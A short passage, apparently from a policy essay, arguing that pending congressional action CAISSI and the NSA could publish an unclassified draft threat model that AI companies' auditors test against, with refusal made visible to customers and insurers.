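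The United States has no body that could do this job now, and giving CAISSI or the NSA the authority would take an act of Congress. Until then, CAISSI and the NSA could publish an unclassified draft threat model, and the companies that signed the White House accord could ask their auditors to test against it. A company could still refuse, but its customers and insurers would know that it had refused.
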